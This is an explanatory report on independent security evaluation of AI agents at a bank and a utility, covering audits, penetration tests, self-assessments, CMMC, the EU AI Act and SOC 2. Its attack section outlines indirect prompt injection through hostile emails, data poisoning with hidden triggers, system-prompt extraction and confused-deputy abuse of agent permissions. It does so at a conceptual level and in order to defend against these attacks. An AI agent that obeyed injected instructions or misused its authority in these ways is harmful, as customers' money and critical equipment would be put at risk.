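# Independent security evaluation of AI systems that handle sensitive data or run critical infrastructure

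## What is evaluated, by whom, and with which methods

In an independent security evaluation, evaluators check how well a computer system withstands attack. They neither built nor run the system, and they do not gain from a good result. The practice is older than today's AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general guide to security testing in 2008, replacing an earlier one. Banks, hospitals and utilities now run AI systems that read confidential records and act on other systems, so evaluators have had to work out which old methods still apply and what to add.

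An AI system consists of a model and its data, prompts, connected tools, user accounts and the computers it runs on. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, querying a database or issuing a payment.

Two invented systems serve as running examples. A retail bank has a service agent that reads customers' email, looks up their accounts and prepares payments, which a clerk releases. The bank rents the underlying language model from a supplier. An electricity company has an assistant that reads sensor logs and drafts maintenance orders and switching orders (instructions to open or close circuit breakers). An engineer approves both kinds of order before anyone acts on them. The assistant works from copies of the logs and has no direct connection to the company's operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment).

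Official advice would discourage at least one of these systems, though both are ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Looking up bank accounts and preparing payments plainly meets neither condition. Drafting switching orders is hard to call low-risk, even with an engineer in between. An organisation that still uses agents for such tasks has more reason to want an independent evaluation.

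### The parts of an AI system

The agencies describe an agent as a language model connected to external tools, external data, memory and planning steps, and they warn that every added component gives attackers another way in. An evaluator also has to cover the agent's interfaces, hosting and suppliers.

The model is a large file of numbers produced by training. An attacker may want to change how it behaves, or to copy it, because it was expensive to make and a private copy gives the attacker time to rehearse further attacks. Attackers may also target two kinds of data. Training data can contain personal records. Retrieved data is what the system fetches while it works, such as the bank's emails and account records or the utility's logs and manuals. An attacker may want to read either kind, or to write to the retrieved data in order to feed text to the model.

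Prompts are instructions given to a model in words. The most important is the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the model's role and limits. Attackers want to read it, to learn the rules or steal the work that went into it, and then to override it. They can often read it easily. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for NIST, reviews research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some pairings of model and dataset.

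Tools and permissions turn the model's output into actions, so an attacker who gains control of them could move money or send an engineer a false order. Attackers can enter through interfaces, such as the mailbox, the chat window and the connection through which other software sends requests, and can also block these interfaces by flooding the system with work. The hosting environment holds passwords, access keys and logs, and the logs may contain copies of confidential records that the rest of the system protects. A weakness in a supplier's widely used model or component can affect many customers at once.

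Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims against generative AI into four groups: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, obtaining restricted information, and getting around its owner's limits on its use. The bank's main concerns are disclosure and false payments, while for the utility a wrong or missing order is worse than a leaked log.

### The main types of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the text is contained in data that the model reads, such as an email to a bank or a contractor's note in a utility's maintenance records, and the legitimate user is often the victim.

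Vassilev and colleagues explain that prompt injection works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can keep commands and data apart in a database query, but language models have no such separation to enforce. For that reason, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. Developers were advised to treat models as "confusable deputies" and to limit the harm that a compromised output can do.

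In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker has chosen, such as to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. This is hard to do in practice because it requires some control over training. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues give, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. An evaluator would therefore want to know early whether the utility's assistant ever retrains on its own logs.

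Extraction attacks draw information out of a model through its answers. Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes recover names, addresses or telephone numbers from a model. Even learning that a person's record was in the training data can be a breach. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, it reveals that the person has the disease. Researchers have also used queries to recover some hidden internal details of commercial models, though queries alone do not yield an exact copy.

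An attacker abuses an agent's permissions by getting the agent to do what the attacker has no right to do, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" pattern. The agencies give the example of an agent that handles purchasing and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's authority, alters contracts and approves payments. Every action runs under a trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate, and an auditor who reads only the logs could pass the system.

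In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker gets in through something the organisation obtained from others, such as a model, dataset or software component. Hidden triggers in a ready-made model can survive further training by the buyer. In another of the agencies' scenarios, which is close to the bank's case, a customer-support agent uses an outside scheduling component with wide access. The system checks the component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can reach account functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

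AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other software, so they also have ordinary flaws such as unpatched servers, weak passwords and missing access checks. An evaluator who only converses with the model will miss these flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage the security of AI systems within existing frameworks.

Rankings of these risks are less certain than they appear. The best-known ranking comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. For its latest list, OWASP (2026) weighed expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that prompt injection came first for the third year running but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that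 teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but difficult to check, because a database looks the same whether defenders stopped an attack or nobody tried one.

Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can then do. This shifts the main question for an evaluator of the bank's agent from whether a hostile email can fool the model to what happens to customers' money after one does.

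### Five kinds of evaluation

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes three basic methods: testing a system to compare its actual behaviour with what is expected, examining documents and settings, and interviewing staff. Examination hardly disturbs the system. Testing gives a more accurate picture, but it can interrupt the system, and lack of time usually limits its scope. It is also less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. Commissioned evaluations combine these methods in different proportions. The durations below are rough norms and vary considerably with scope.

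| Kind | Question | Access | Output | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which known weaknesses seem to be present? | Network access, sometimes a login | Automated list of possible weaknesses | Hours to days |
| Compliance audit | Do the stated controls exist and work, measured against a standard or law? | Documents, staff, samples of records and settings | Audit report, sometimes an attestation or certificate | Weeks, often on records that cover several months |
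| Penetration test | Which weaknesses can an attacker exploit within agreed limits? | Anything from the public interface to internal accounts and design documents | Demonstrated weaknesses with proposed remedies | One to several weeks |
| Red teaming | Can an attacker reach a set goal, or draw forbidden behaviour from a model? | Often only what an outsider would have | Account of the attack, or an attack success rate | Days for automated probing of a model, weeks or months for a full exercise |
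| Threat-led penetration test | Could realistic, named attackers succeed against the live systems, and would staff notice? | Live systems and current intelligence on attackers, under an authority's oversight | Account of attack and response, with a plan for repairs | Several months or more |

In the row on audits, "control" means any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as an access rule, a log or the clerk's approval of the bank's payments.

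A scan checks a system for known weaknesses and reports possible problems, whereas a penetration tester tries to exploit those weaknesses to confirm them or rule them out. Scans suit ordinary software better than models. A scanner can recognise an outdated mail server by its version number, but it can't tell that way whether a bank's AI agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

Results also depend on what the testers and defenders know. Testers may have full knowledge of a system (white-box), almost none (black-box) or something in between (grey-box). The bank can hand over its own prompts and permission settings but not the internals of a model it rents, so most tests of its agent will be grey-box at best. Scarfone and colleagues separate overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert ones, which senior management approves without telling the IT staff. Covert testers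 must move slowly to avoid notice, and they usually exploit the simplest weaknesses that let them in, so they miss many others. But covert tests give a better indication of everyday security, because nobody is on special alert. A threat-led test is similar to a covert test but more demanding, because testers need information on how a specific adversary operates before they can imitate it.

"Red teaming" has two meanings, and readers of test reports need to know which applies. In general security, it is an attack exercise with a goal, and its targets include people and procedures. In AI, it also covers any adversarial probing of a model for harmful or forbidden behaviour, much of it automated. Such probing usually yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal under stated conditions. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic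 Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that the rate describes a single session and may differ in a repeat test, and that probes for a banking chatbot must concern banking for the rate to be meaningful. A bank can therefore learn little about an agent with access to accounts from a low rate that the model's supplier measured on general questions.

### Who evaluates, and what independence requires

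In a first-party evaluation, an organisation checks its own system, usually by assessing itself against a list of questions or controls. Work by an internal audit department also counts as first-party, because the same board employs the auditors and answers for the system. A second-party evaluation is a check by someone with a stake in the relationship, typically a customer examining a supplier, as when the bank reviews the company behind its model. The customer has less reason to be strict once it has signed the contract and its service depends on the product. A third-party evaluation comes from a body outside that relationship, such as an audit firm, a testing company or a public authority.

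A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent, because the organisation under evaluation usually pays the evaluator and may hire the same firm again. At a minimum, the evaluator should have had no part in designing or running the system, and neither the fee nor future work should depend on the verdict. The evaluator also needs enough say over the scope to examine the risky parts, and a way to report bad news to someone other than the team whose work is under test. An honest outsider who may examine only the chat window of the bank's agent can still produce a misleading report.

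*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses a financial conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits, and the paper recommends more work on red-team specifications and audit protocols. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop behind the ranking. The research institute RAND therefore had reviewers without a financial interest read the full disclosure, then judge whether the method could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is considerably better than disclosure alone, but RAND also employs several of the authors, so readers still have to trust its procedure.

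The ranking also suggests that evaluation methods are still unsettled. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research contributed to it. It places developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Until evaluators share such protocols, two competent, independent firms can test the same agent in quite different ways, so a buyer has to read the scope and method before the verdict.

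### Why the bank and the utility each need several kinds of evidence

If a penetration tester sends the bank's agent a hostile email and the agent prepares a payment to the wrong account, the bank has learned something that no audit of documents would have shown. The same test would probably not show whether the bank withdraws access from staff who leave, or whether clerks read payments before releasing them in a busy week. An auditor can check the withdrawal of access from several months of records. Checking what the clerks do requires observing them or running a test without telling them. For the rented model, the bank has to rely partly on evidence from its supplier, and it should ask who produced that evidence.

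The utility has less freedom to attack its own systems, because any direct contact between tester and system can cause an unexpected halt. Testers can work on a duplicate, but it lacks the live equipment and the engineers under pressure. Some dangers also develop too slowly to appear in a test of a few weeks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists risks that include models of a physical process drifting over time and the bypassing of safety processes. Drift shows up in operating records covering several months. The utility can find out whether an engineer would catch a plausible switching order that skips a safety step only by putting such orders in front of engineers, in a controlled exercise away from the live network.

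## Self-assessment guides and how their results compare with outside checks

The bank and the utility will probably both begin with a self-assessment, because they can start at once and no outsider needs access to customer records. Customers and regulators often ask for the result. How much weight they should give it depends partly on how closely self-assessments match outside checks. The most useful data come from American defence contractors, who graded their own security before government assessors checked it.

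### What the guides contain

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Each function lists desired outcomes. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. Another is that people who did not build the system, either colleagues or outsiders, take part in regular assessments.

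For each of these outcomes, a team at the utility would record what it had decided and done about its maintenance assistant, along with the evidence and any gaps. NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so two utilities can both follow the framework while doing very different amounts of testing. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, according to AlgeriaTech.

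Security is only one of many risks in that framework. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, covers it directly. The profile adds considerations specific to AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes for any organisation (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*). Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A bank that already uses the older catalogue could therefore extend its existing self-assessment to the service agent.

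The profile is unfinished. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. In mid-November NIST's web page for the project, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, describe the next step as an initial public draft, which would normally come before a final version. A supplier that advertises conformity with the profile has assessed itself against a text that may change.

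The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI services. Version 1.1 contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). In a matching questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, the provider answers yes/no questions about the controls and describes how its service implements each one. Completed questionnaires go into a public registry, which prospective customers can read before any contract talks. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), for example, is the entry for an AI service within insurance software that handles policies, claims and billing.

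The registry belongs to the Alliance's STAR programme (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), which applies one list of controls at two levels of scrutiny. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched both levels for AI that October. At Level 1, the company completes the questionnaire and publishes it. At Level 2, it submits the same questionnaire but also needs assurance from a third party, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI FAQ* (2025) lists several ways to provide this assurance, using ISO certificates or SOC 2, a type of accountant's report.

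The difference between the levels may be smaller than it appears from their labels. An outside auditor can certify a company's general arrangements for managing AI without testing whether each answer in the questionnaire is true. A bank that sees "Level 2" beside a supplier's name should ask which answers the auditor tested and how.

The Alliance also offers automated grading of the answers through a tool called Valid-AI-ted. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that when the Alliance introduced the tool for cloud providers, members could submit as often as they liked and other companies could resubmit up to ten times. Companies that pass earn a badge. A company can pass by revising a vague answer, which improves its documentation and perhaps the control it describes, but the tool grades only the written answers and nobody inspects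 the system.

### One control, checked in three ways

One control matters a good deal for the bank: the agent can read only the requesting customer's records.

A self-assessor, perhaps a compliance officer who has spoken to the engineers, might answer yes and add this note: "The agent looks up accounts through a service that limits each query to the identified customer. We reviewed the settings in March." From the note, a reader learns where the bank enforces the limit and can ask further questions. But the self-assessor could sincerely answer yes and still be wrong. The service may identify customers properly in the chat window but rely on the sender's address for email, which anyone can forge. Or the limit may exist only as a sentence in the system prompt, in which case it holds only as long as the model follows it.

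An auditor asks for the evidence behind the yes, including the written access rule, the current settings, a list of every account and tool through which the agent reaches customer data, and the approvals for any changes. The auditor might then pick 40 sessions from the past six months and check whether the agent opened only the records of the customer who wrote in. The audit could expose a forgotten account with wide access, or a setting that somebody loosened in May and never restored. It would probably miss the forged address, because all 40 sessions would look correct if no attacker had used that weakness yet.

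A penetration tester creates two fictitious customers, gives the second some distinctive records, and writes to the agent as the first. The tester asks directly for the other customer's data, tries a forged identity and indirect prompt injection, and checks whether the agent's memory retains anything from an earlier conversation. The tester and the bank have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. The control restricts what the agent may read, so the agent breaks it by opening the second customer's file, even if it then declines to reveal the contents. A tester who saw only the replies would record a pass. Even with access to the logs, the tester learns only about the attacks tried and the version running that week.

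### Self-scores and government assessments

Defence contractors in the United States must protect sensitive but unclassified information under NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 security requirements. For several years they mostly assessed their own compliance. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, sampled 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the controls at nine. Many companies lacked important controls and the department had often failed to check for them, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. The sample was not statistical, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for contractors in general. In a later audit, from 2022, the office still found contractors that left inactive accounts open and did not restrict removable media. It attributed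 these problems to contracting officers who had not verified compliance.

The Pentagon scores contractors against a set of security requirements. A contractor starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. Inside Defense reported that the department has "low" confidence in a score the contractor calculates itself. Confidence rises to "medium" after government assessors review the contractor's security plan, and a "high" assessment includes a site visit. A clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give assessors the access they need for medium and high assessments.

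In September 2022 an official from the government's assessment centre presented a comparison of self-assessed and assessor scores for 16 contractors, according to a vendor's account of the meeting, Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* (2022). The contractors had given themselves 56.1 points on average, while assessors who reviewed their security plans gave them an average of −57.8. Even if every disputed requirement carried the full five points, the 114-point gap would amount to about 23 of the 110 requirements per contractor.

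Some of that gap may reflect poor paperwork rather than missing controls, because the assessors worked from documents and gave no credit to a plan that merely restated a requirement or affirmed that the company met it. Etactics also does not explain how the centre chose the 16. The department wanted to learn more about smaller companies, and if assessors also favoured companies whose scores looked too high, the average would overstate the gap for contractors as a whole.

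A second finding from the same meeting is harder to explain as a paperwork problem. After the department announced in March 2022 that it would start these reviews, assessors noticed contractors lowering their own scores, apparently because someone might check them. The assessors counted more than 150 scores that had fallen by over 100 points, including one that went from perfect to the worst possible. But the contractors who revised their scores were self-selected, and a rate can't be calculated without the total number of scores on file. Some scores also rose significantly.

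The centre hypothesised that contractors did not understand the requirements, though dishonesty is also a possible explanation. Some believed they needed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) only for connections to outside systems, when the requirement covers any network access. A company that believed this would have answered yes in good faith. Answers also go out of date. The most common failure involved encryption products that need government validation, which a routine software update can end.

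Volunteers probably bias the figures the other way. In 2022 contractors could also request a joint assessment by a private assessor and the government centre. Companies that expect to fail have little reason to volunteer, so a pass rate among volunteers would make self-scores in general look more accurate than they are.

Self-scores have since risen. In an annual survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to these contractors, the mean rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Yet only 63% of contractors in the 2026 survey reported using multi-factor authentication, and 1% said they were completely ready for certification, according to MeriTalk. CyberSheath calls this a "confidence disconnect". Part of the rise may well reflect real security work, but the survey can't show whether it does, because contractors reported both their scores and their practices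 themselves.

These contractors were answering questions about ordinary security, where terms such as encryption and authentication have fairly settled meanings. A question about what an AI agent can read leaves more room for honest mistakes, so there is little reason to expect AI questionnaires to be more accurate.

### The American retreat from third-party checks

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from what the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) calls a "self-attestation" model. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, relies on self-assessment. In the second, due on 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited private assessor.

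On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase. Officials also told contracting staff to remove outside assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The memorandum, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, also reported a shortage, with around 100 assessor organisations, and quoted experts who thought the programme needed thousands.

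SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from companies that would have had to pay. In late October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now, the department's chief information officer lists only self-assessments and selected government assessments as permissible CMMC requirements. The department has thus gone back to relying mainly on a method in which it has "low" confidence. Its stated reasons concern the price and supply of outside checks, not whether self-scores have become more accurate.

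### Cyber Essentials in Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme also has a self-assessed and a tested version. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a senior manager signs it, and an outside assessor marks the answers without examining any computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the same controls on a sample of the organisation's devices.

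An organisation needs the ordinary certificate before it can get Plus, so the scheme could in principle be used to measure the share of organisations whose answers fail at the first test. The number of certificates issued does not show this, because an organisation that fails can make repairs and try again. Even the first-attempt failure rate would be subject to a selection effect, because organisations usually apply for Plus when a customer demands it or when they are confident, and they prepare for the visit. Those that stop at the questionnaire could be considerably worse.

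### Where EU law allows self-assessment

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers normally assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, so a bank that builds an agent for itself can be one. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the annex's eight areas must use "internal control", which involves no outside body. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has applied recognised standards in full.

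Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can investigate later, but no outside body has to check the system before the provider signs. AI that forms part of a product covered by other EU safety laws, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment those laws prescribe, which often involves an outside body.

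The bank's agent probably falls outside Annex III if it only reads email, looks up accounts and prepares payments. It would fall inside if it also judged whether individual customers were creditworthy. The annex also covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the utility's assistant, which drafts switching orders for an engineer to approve, counts as one.

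Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its life and to withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection by name, though an attacker who plants instructions in an email is plainly trying to alter the system's outputs. It also does not set a maximum attack success rate or require a penetration test. The provider initially decides what is "appropriate" and, under internal control, also judges whether it has achieved it.

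These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The case for self-assessment

The most obvious argument for self-assessment is cost. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. The saving is about a third, presumably not more because most of the money goes into putting controls in place, which both routes require. Outside assessors are also scarce, and requiring third-party assessments would not protect data if businesses couldn't get them in time.

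Staff also know things that an outsider with two weeks and a fixed scope may never learn. An engineer at the bank may remember that a nightly job copies customers' emails into a second database, or that the agent still has a permission left over from a trial. Whether the questionnaire includes that knowledge depends on who fills it in and what happens to people who answer no.

An organisation can repeat its own checks whenever the system changes, which matters for an AI agent whose supplier may replace the model several times a year. SC Media reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Self-assessment can have the same problem, since a contractor at the second CMMC level reassesses itself only every three years and affirms its compliance annually in between.

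Self-assessment is also good preparation for an audit. The government's assessment centre publishes the database of objectives that its assessors use, so contractors can test themselves against the same criteria. The bank could do much the same with the Alliance's questionnaire by attaching a setting, a log extract or a test result to every yes, and asking a colleague from another team to try to prove the answer wrong. If the bank also knew that an outsider would check a few answers, but not which ones, it would have a reason to correct the doubtful ones first.

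## Compliance audits and certificates

A compliance audit ends in a report or certificate that the organisation can show to others. Auditors examine the bank's own agent, and the bank reads the audit reports of the company that supplies its model.

### An audit of the bank's agent

Suppose the bank wants certificates under two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. A certification body, usually a private company, may audit the bank against both at once. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and impartial. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists clause by clause many of the rules that certifiers must follow.

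The audit starts with its scope, which the bank proposes and the certifier settles after discussion. The scope has to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The bank might list the agent, its prompts, the account look-up service and the payment queue, and leave out the rented model because it can't show anyone the model's internals. Its risk assessment still has to cover the connection to the model, so an auditor would read the supplier contract and ask what the bank does when the supplier replaces the model.

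The criteria are the two standards and the bank's own written procedures. If the bank's access procedure requires two approvals, the auditor holds the bank to two, even though neither standard sets a number.

The certifier then works in two stages. Stage 1 is mostly document review. The auditor requests the access policy, the risk assessment, an inventory of the agent's tools and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the bank has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. The bank must declare beforehand anything it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit properly without that material, the audit must wait until the certifier and the bank agree on access.

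In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the bank does what its documents describe. According to NABCB, the methods include interviews, observation and review of records. The auditor might interview the engineer who maintains the agent, the manager who approves access and a clerk who releases payments. Interviews are weak evidence that a control works, but they are a good way to learn what to examine. For example, an engineer may mention that urgent changes are approved by chat message.

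The auditor next examines records of access changes. Over the past year, say, the bank made 320 changes to what the agent and its administrators could reach. The auditor should take this list directly from the system that grants access, because a list prepared by the agent's team could omit some changes. With an AI agent, a developer can also widen access by adding a tool to a configuration file. The bank's ticketing system may not count that as an access change, in which case the sample will never include it.

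The auditor picks 25 of the 320 changes. For each one, the auditor checks that someone requested the change, that someone other than the person who made it approved it beforehand, and that what the system shows today matches what the approver allowed. Twenty-four pass. In the other case, an engineer let the agent edit customers' saved payees on a Sunday in June to clear a backlog, and the approval came three days later. The engineer meant the permission to last a day, but the agent still has it in September. An attacker who tricked the model with a hostile email could have changed the account number saved under a familiar payee's name, and a clerk checking names would have released the payment.

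If the auditor drew the 25 changes at random, one exception gives a best estimate of about 13 similar faults among the 320 changes, but at 95% confidence the number could be as high as 54. Even if all 25 had passed, as many as 34 of the 320 could have been faulty at the same confidence level. The rules require only "appropriate" sampling, and auditors often choose by judgement. That can work better than random sampling if they pick the riskiest changes, but then nobody can calculate an error rate. Either way, the audit report must carry a disclaimer that it is based on samples.

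The auditor records the exception against a specific requirement, sets out the evidence and checks the facts with the bank. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because they would later be judging their own advice, so the bank has to find the cause itself. Checking all 320 changes for the same fault and making temporary permissions expire automatically would be a better response than just removing the permission and reminding staff of the rules. The certifier then verifies that the correction worked.

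The certifier's next step depends on how serious the finding is. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before granting a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it need only accept the bank's plan to correct it. A late approval on its own would probably be minor. An unnoticed permission to edit payees is harder to classify, and two auditors might well disagree. The bank could therefore receive its certificate with a minor nonconformity still uncorrected, and a customer who sees only the certificate would not know about it.

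People who took no part in the audit make the final decision. The certifier then carries out a smaller surveillance audit at least once every calendar year and a recertification audit in the third year. Between audits, the bank must report major changes to its management system. A new version of the rented model could change the agent's behavior without changing the management system, so the certifier might not hear of it for months.

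### SOC 2 reports

The bank's supplier may well offer a SOC 2 report, which is common among American technology companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A licensed accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them, so the result is an attestation, not a certificate. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A bank that sends customers' emails to a supplier would want confidentiality included.

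In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months. In an audit of the bank's agent, a Type 1 accountant would confirm that an approval procedure existed on, say, 30 June, but only a Type 2 accountant would sample the year's changes and might find the one from that Sunday. *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, from the compliance vendor Nexurion, advises many organisations to plan directly for Type 2.

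A reader should start with the description of the system, which the supplier's management writes. A supplier with five products may describe only one of them, so the bank needs to check that the description includes the service it uses. It also needs to check that the period the report covers is recent. Suppliers often cover the months since the end of that period with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no accountant checks this letter.

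Most reports also exclude the supplier's own suppliers. The model company may rent its computers from a cloud provider, and under the usual "carve-out" method the accountant does not examine the provider's controls. The bank would then also need the cloud provider's report.

A Type 2 report lists exceptions in its table of tests and results, usually towards the back. An accountant can find several and still give a clean ("unqualified") opinion if other controls made up for the failures, so the bank should read the exceptions as well as the opinion. It should also check how the accountant tested each control, because "inquired of management" is much weaker evidence than "inspected a sample of 25 changes". The supplier's replies to the exceptions may appear alongside them, but the accountant does not normally give an opinion on those replies.

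Finally, the report lists duties that the supplier leaves to its customers. For a rented model, these might include protecting the access keys, removing former employees' accounts and limiting what the model's tools may do. The accountant assumes that customers do all this, so even a flawless report on the supplier does not protect the bank if it gives its agent too much authority.

SOC 2 has so far had little to do with AI-specific attacks. According to the consultancy Tevora (2026), the criteria in force as of August 2026 were still those of 2017, with "points of focus" revised in 2022. Points of focus are considerations that help a company and its auditor decide whether the company meets a criterion. The 2022 revision is relevant to the bank's Sunday change because it emphasised separating duties, so that nobody approves or tests their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates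 to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft update to its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes new points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, AI governance, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Most customers will probably not see reports based on them before 2028.

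Even then, the effect may be modest. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criteria. An accountant who considers prompt manipulation under the new text could accept a written policy, a filter and a record of someone else's penetration test, without attacking the model. The bank may already have completed a questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, whose *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* similarly tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

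The AICPA is a membership body for the accountants who sell these examinations, so it has an interest in extending them to AI. It has been campaigning for this since at least July 2025, when it and its Canadian counterpart published a paper on accountants' role in AI assurance. CPA Canada's press release *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) described accountants as "uniquely positioned" to help.

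### The ISO standards

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27001 identifies the risks to its information, selects controls to reduce them, checks whether they work and corrects what fails. It compares its choices with an annex to the 2022 edition, which lists 93 controls for areas such as access, backups and suppliers. The certificate applies to this process, which the standard calls an information security management system. The process covers prompt injection only if the organisation identifies it as a risk.

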